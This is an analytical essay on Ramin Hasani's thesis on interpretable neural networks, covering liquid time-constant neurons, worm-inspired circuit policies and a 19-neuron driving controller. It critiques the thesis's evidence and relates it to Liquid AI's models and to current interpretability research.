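An auditor could use the same test signals without isolating the cells. The tutorial *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) treats a whole LSTM layer as one system. The researcher runs the layer on real data until it reaches its normal operating range, then cuts off the input and watches how the hidden state evolves. An auditor could similarly feed a step or a sinusoid into the intact layer and record each cell's response while the cells continue to receive each other's signals. The five metrics would still apply.

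Few people seem to have used the audit, and it is hard to find published work that uses, extends or criticises it. Hasani uploaded the code on 6 September 2018. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code had not changed by March 2023 and had one star and two copies made by other users. The team had planned to apply the method to more kinds of data and to follow LSTM cells during training. The repository, *Response charactrization for interpretation of the dynamics of long short term memory*, includes scripts for creating the data and drawing the ablation and capacity plots, which other researchers could use as a starting point for calculating the missing correlations.

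## The thesis's own interpretable networks and Hasani's later argument

Most of the thesis is about building networks small enough for people to follow. Their basic unit is the liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron, which Hasani and his colleagues adapted from biologists' models of nerve cells in small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*.

### The liquid time-constant neuron

A nerve cell's membrane stores electric charge and slowly leaks it. Hasani writes the state x of a cell that receives a signal from one neighbour, with state xⱼ, as

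C·dx/dt = g·(x_leak − x) + w·σ(xⱼ)·(E − x)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and g is the strength of the leak, which pulls the state towards a resting value, x_leak. The synapse, the connection from the neighbour, pulls the state towards another value, E. This pull grows with the neighbour's activity, up to a maximum strength of w. A high E makes the synapse excitatory and a low E makes it inhibitory.

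Dividing by C, writing τ for C/g and collecting the terms in x gives the LTC equation:

dx/dt = −(1/τ + (w/C)·σ(xⱼ))·x + x_leak/τ + (w/C)·σ(xⱼ)·E

In a standard continuous-time RNN, the factor in front of x is always −1/τ. Here it also depends on the neighbour's activity, so the neuron's effective time constant is

τ_eff = 1 / (1/τ + (w/C)·σ(xⱼ))

Suppose τ is 1 second, w/C is 4 per second, x_leak is 0 and E is 1. When the neighbour is silent (σ = 0), the time constant is 1 second and the neuron's state moves towards 0. At σ = 0.5, the time constant is a third of a second and the state moves towards 0.67. At σ = 1, the time constant is a fifth of a second and the state moves towards 0.8. A stronger signal therefore makes the neuron react faster and changes where it settles. The time constant never exceeds τ. Once the state is between x_leak and E, it stays there, so it needs no artificial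 cap like the one Hasani's team put on the LSTM.

Hasani argues that LTC neurons make networks easier to audit because fewer of them are needed. He fed a cosine wave into a single LTC neuron and trained standard continuous-time RNNs to reproduce its output. One standard neuron had a mean squared error of 0.0102, and ten were needed to reduce it to about 0.0003. The comparison favours the LTC neuron because its own output was the target.

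He also calls the LTC network a causal model, because its equation resembles those of dynamic causal modelling, a method for analysing brain scans. That method separates how brain regions influence each other without input, how an input changes those influences, and how the input acts on the regions directly. The terms of the LTC equation divide similarly, which helps an engineer say what each parameter does. But a network with this equation can still learn a misleading correlation, such as steering by the trees beside the road.

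### What each neuron does in a worm-inspired circuit

*Neuronal Circuit Policies* (Lechner, Hasani and Grosu, March 2018) proposed to create "interpretable control agents" from a circuit in the worm's nervous system. This circuit makes the worm move forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish. Touch-sensitive neurons pass the signal to two competing command neurons, AVB for forward movement and AVA for reversal. The researchers kept the wiring and retrained the strengths of the connections by random search, in which a program changed the parameters at random and kept the changes that improved performance.

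*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, September 2018) extended the work. Its worm circuit had 11 neurons and 28 synapses. According to the thesis, the circuit learned to control a simulated running robot in about 73% of training runs, compared with 10% for an LSTM with the same number of neurons and none for a simple feedforward network, which has no memory. On two easier tasks, the feedforward network succeeded in every run, while the worm circuit succeeded in 90% of runs at balancing a pole and 80% at driving an underpowered car up a hill.

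The team also trained the circuit in simulation to park a wheeled robot, and then ran it on a real one. Hasani used this task for a second audit method, which looks at the neurons while they work together:

1. Record the activity of every neuron while the robot parks.
2. Choose a pair, such as AVA and RGT, the motor neuron that turns the robot right. Plot one neuron's activity against the other's and join successive moments with short lines.
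3. Measure the angle of each line. A positive angle means that both neurons became more active or both became less active. A negative angle means that they moved in opposite directions.
4. Count the positive and negative angles, and label the neuron as helping the motor neuron, opposing it or switching between the two.

In the analysis, the neurons AVM, AVD and AVA contributed positively to right turns, and PVD, PLM and PVC contributed negatively. DVA and AVB switched between the two. Plots of activity along the robot's path showed a similar pattern, with AVA highly active in the right turn and AVB in the left.

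The labelling rule in the thesis can't be right as written. It calls a contribution positive if there are more than half as many positive angles as negative ones, and negative if the reverse holds. With 600 positive and 400 negative angles, both conditions are true. Any recording with rising or falling activity meets at least one of the conditions, so it can never be labelled "switching". Hasani probably meant that one sign must outnumber the other by a clear margin, but the size of that margin affects which neurons count as contributors.

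This method avoids a weakness of the LSTM audit, because each neuron keeps receiving signals from the others. But it measures correlation, and two neurons that respond to the same sensor will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. Switching AVD off during a right turn would show whether the robot needs it for the turn. The method also counts a small change in activity as much as a large one. Some of the findings follow from the set-up. The researchers had assigned RGT to right turns and placed it under AVA's control, so an engineer would expect AVA to be active during one.

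Chapter 5 builds the wiring from rules. The engineer lists the robot's actions and gives each one a command neuron. If two actions exclude each other, the engineer connects their neurons so that they compete. If an action must continue for a while, its neuron excites itself, so that it can remain either on or off. An engineer can tell what a connection is for from the rule that put it there, which makes this the clearest case of interpretability by design in the thesis. But the rules work only when someone can list the actions in advance, which is possible for parallel parking but not for ordinary driving.

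### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

For driving, Hasani's team designed the neural circuit policy (NCP), which is layered like the worm's nervous system but doesn't copy its wiring. Five convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, reduce each camera image to 32 numbers. These go to 12 interneurons, then to 6 command neurons and then to a single motor neuron, whose output sets the steering. In total, the circuit has 19 neurons and 253 synapses.

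Hasani compares this with a leading driving network that has 1,100 neurons and 4.94 million synapses in its decision-making layers. The table also includes the image-processing layers.

| Network | Parameters in image layers | Control neurons | Control synapses | Control parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 79,420 | 19 | 253 | 1,065 |
| Standard continuous-time RNN | 79,420 | 64 | 6,112 | 6,273 |
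| LSTM | 79,420 | 64 | 24,640 | 24,897 |

The NCP's size advantage depends heavily on what one counts. The comparison model has nearly 20,000 times as many synapses as the NCP's control circuit, but only 63 times as many parameters as the whole NCP system (5.07 million against 80,485). The LSTM system is only about 30% larger than the NCP system. Almost 99% of the NCP system's parameters are in its image layers, which are no easier to understand than those of the other networks. LTC synapses are also more complicated, with about four trainable parameters each, compared with about one in the LSTM.

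The networks with memory performed similarly on recorded drives. The LSTM's average squared error was 3.17 and the NCP's was 3.22, a negligible difference given how much the errors varied between test sets. The team then tested the networks in a Toyota Prius on a private road at about 16 km/h, adding random noise to the camera images and counting a crash whenever a person had to steer the car back. The NCP left the road least often under noise. Hasani puts its robustness advantage at 200% to 1,200%.

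These percentages come from two or three laps at each noise level on a single track. The team had trained the networks for this test on 94 minutes of driving on the same track, so the results are evidence that the NCP is robust to camera noise on a familiar road. They don't show how it would handle rain, glare or a new road, although Hasani writes that it can drive in "previously unseen environments".

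The team plotted the activity of the 19 neurons on a map of the track. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. A command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. The motor neuron's time constant also changed, so it reacted more smoothly in bends. Hasani concludes that his team could identify the function of every control neuron, which he considers practically infeasible in large models.

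The small size made this possible, since a person can look at 19 maps but not at thousands. The team still had to discover the roles after training. Apart from the order of the layers and the number of connections, a program had chosen the wiring at random, including whether each synapse would excite or inhibit. The maps are therefore a post-hoc interpretation of a small network. They can show that an interneuron responds to left turns, but not which part of the image made it respond. If the car mistook a shadow for a bend, an engineer would have to look in the image layers to find out why.

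Hasani's team also analyzed each network as a whole using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns of joint activity that account for most of the variation. A single pattern explained 92% of the variation in the NCP, 60% in the standard continuous-time RNN and 51% in the LSTM. In the LSTM audit, the same researchers had objected that such methods make single cells harder to examine.

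### Does the network watch the road?

According to the thesis, only the NCP consistently learned to attend to the road's horizon. The LSTM mostly attended to the roadsides, and the attention of the standard continuous-time RNN changed with the light. Adding noise to the images disturbed the NCP's attention least. Hasani takes these results as evidence that the network had learned the true causal structure of the task.

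The evidence comes from saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. Hasani's team made them with VisualBackProp, which averages the activity in the last image layer, enlarges the result to the size of the layer before, multiplies it by that layer's activity and repeats this back to the first layer. The calculation does not use the 19 control neurons. A bright patch therefore shows where the image layers were active, but that activity may not have affected the control neurons. To test whether the road caused the steering, the researchers could have edited the roadside out of the images and checked whether the car still steered correctly.

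All the networks with memory had image layers of the same design, so the difference in attention must have arisen in training. Hasani suggests that the LTC neurons led the image layers to focus on the road, but he does not specify the mechanism. The training settings could also explain the difference. The team trained the NCP's image layers with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.000025, one twentieth of the rate for the other networks. They also trained the NCP for 55 passes through the data and the LSTM for 12. Training an LSTM with the NCP's settings would help separate the effect of the neurons from that of the settings.

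### The argument against explaining black boxes

In his closing chapter, Hasani discusses the use of black boxes, systems whose workings people cannot follow, in medicine, transport and other fields where mistakes cause serious harm. He warns that explanations produced after training, which many researchers pursue, "are likely to cause widespread confusion" and could contribute to fatal accidents. He prefers algorithms designed to be interpretable from the start, and gives the driving network as an example.

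He cites *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Rudin's main point is that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users don't know which. She also disputes the common belief that an interpretable model has to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or the number of previous offences.

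Rudin's argument is weaker for camera images, where a single pixel means little and most successful systems learn their own features. It also counts against some of Hasani's evidence, because his claim about attention to the road relies on saliency maps. Rudin criticises these maps because they show which part of an image a network relies on but not what it does with that part. The rule-built parking circuit fits her recommendation better than the driving network does.

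The work on worm circuits ran in parallel with the LSTM audit, so the limits of the audit, which itself explains a network after training, are unlikely to have led Hasani to this view. Lechner and colleagues were already presenting their worm circuit as interpretable in March 2018, six months before the audit appeared online. The thesis also lists a 2017 workshop paper on controlling machines with worm circuits. The second worm paper and the audit both came out in September 2018.

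Hasani also does not describe the audit as a disappointment in the thesis. He ends the driving chapter by asking how people can understand successful modern RNNs, and introduces the audit as a way to find out. In the conclusions he gives it only a few sentences, calling it general and scalable. His warning about black boxes, which cites Rudin, comes earlier, in the discussion of driving. He may have learned from the audit how hard an ordinary LSTM is to interpret, but he does not give that as a reason for his view.

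### From the driving network to Liquid AI

Hasani and his colleagues published the driving work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2020. The paper's working title in the thesis referred to "high-fidelity" driving agents. The published title, *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, includes the claim about interpretability.

Speed then became a larger concern. Hasani had asked in his thesis whether a formula could replace the step-by-step solution of the neurons' equations, and he, Lechner and colleagues gave an approximate one in their 2021 paper on closed-form networks. He also continued to work on interpretability. With Wang and colleagues, he later used decision trees, which break a decision into a series of simple questions, to find out what the neurons in compact robot controllers had learned. They again analyzed the networks after training, and had chosen them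 partly because they were small.

In 2023 Hasani founded Liquid AI with Lechner, Amini and Rus. The company now makes language models that run on phones, laptops and vehicles, and their published design differs greatly from the LTC neuron. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* describes a model of 16 blocks. Ten are short convolutions, which combine each piece of text with a few of its neighbours. Gates then multiply the results by numbers that depend on the input. The other six blocks use attention, which most large language models use to compare each word with earlier ones. Neither kind of block needs a differential equation or gives a neuron a time constant. The newer LFM2.5-8B-A1B has 18 gated convolution layers out of 24, according to The Daily Pac's *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026).

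The gated convolutions do keep one idea from the LTC neuron, that the input affects how the network processes signals. The input changes how fast an LTC neuron reacts and how strongly a signal passes through a gated convolution. But LSTMs also have input-dependent gates, so this feature alone doesn't make a model easy to interpret.

Liquid AI promotes its models on grounds other than interpretability. When it announced LFM2 in July 2025, it claimed records for speed, energy efficiency and quality among models of its class (Liquid AI, 2025). The description of its *LFM2.5-VL-3B*, a model that handles text and images, lists better object detection, better reading of text in images and efficient operation as its strengths.

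The thesis's argument would be hard to apply to these models because of their size. The smallest LFM2 model has 350 million parameters, more than 4,000 times as many as the entire driving system. Hasani wrote in 2020 that explaining very large networks is "hard if not practically infeasible". Nobody can draw a map for every unit of a language model and identify the unit's function from it, so anyone who wants to know how a Liquid AI model reaches an answer will need the post-hoc methods he warned against.

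### Post-hoc interpretation today

Those methods have advanced considerably since the thesis, but researchers have lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that his team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now picks specific safety problems and uses measurable tasks to check whether its methods help. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he named Anthropic's work on whether a model recognises that it is being tested as an influence.

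The unit of analysis has also changed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes continuing work on sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into patterns, only a few of which are active at any time. A pattern can involve many neurons, which fits Hasani's suspicion that networks store knowledge in groups of neurons.

Part of Hasani's warning still applies to this work, since an explanation that is sometimes wrong can give false confidence. Such an explanation can still be useful if it helps engineers catch some failures and they have other safeguards. Rudin and Hasani would prefer a model that needs no separate explanation, but the thesis's examples are small controllers for robots and a car, which do not show that the approach would work for a language model.
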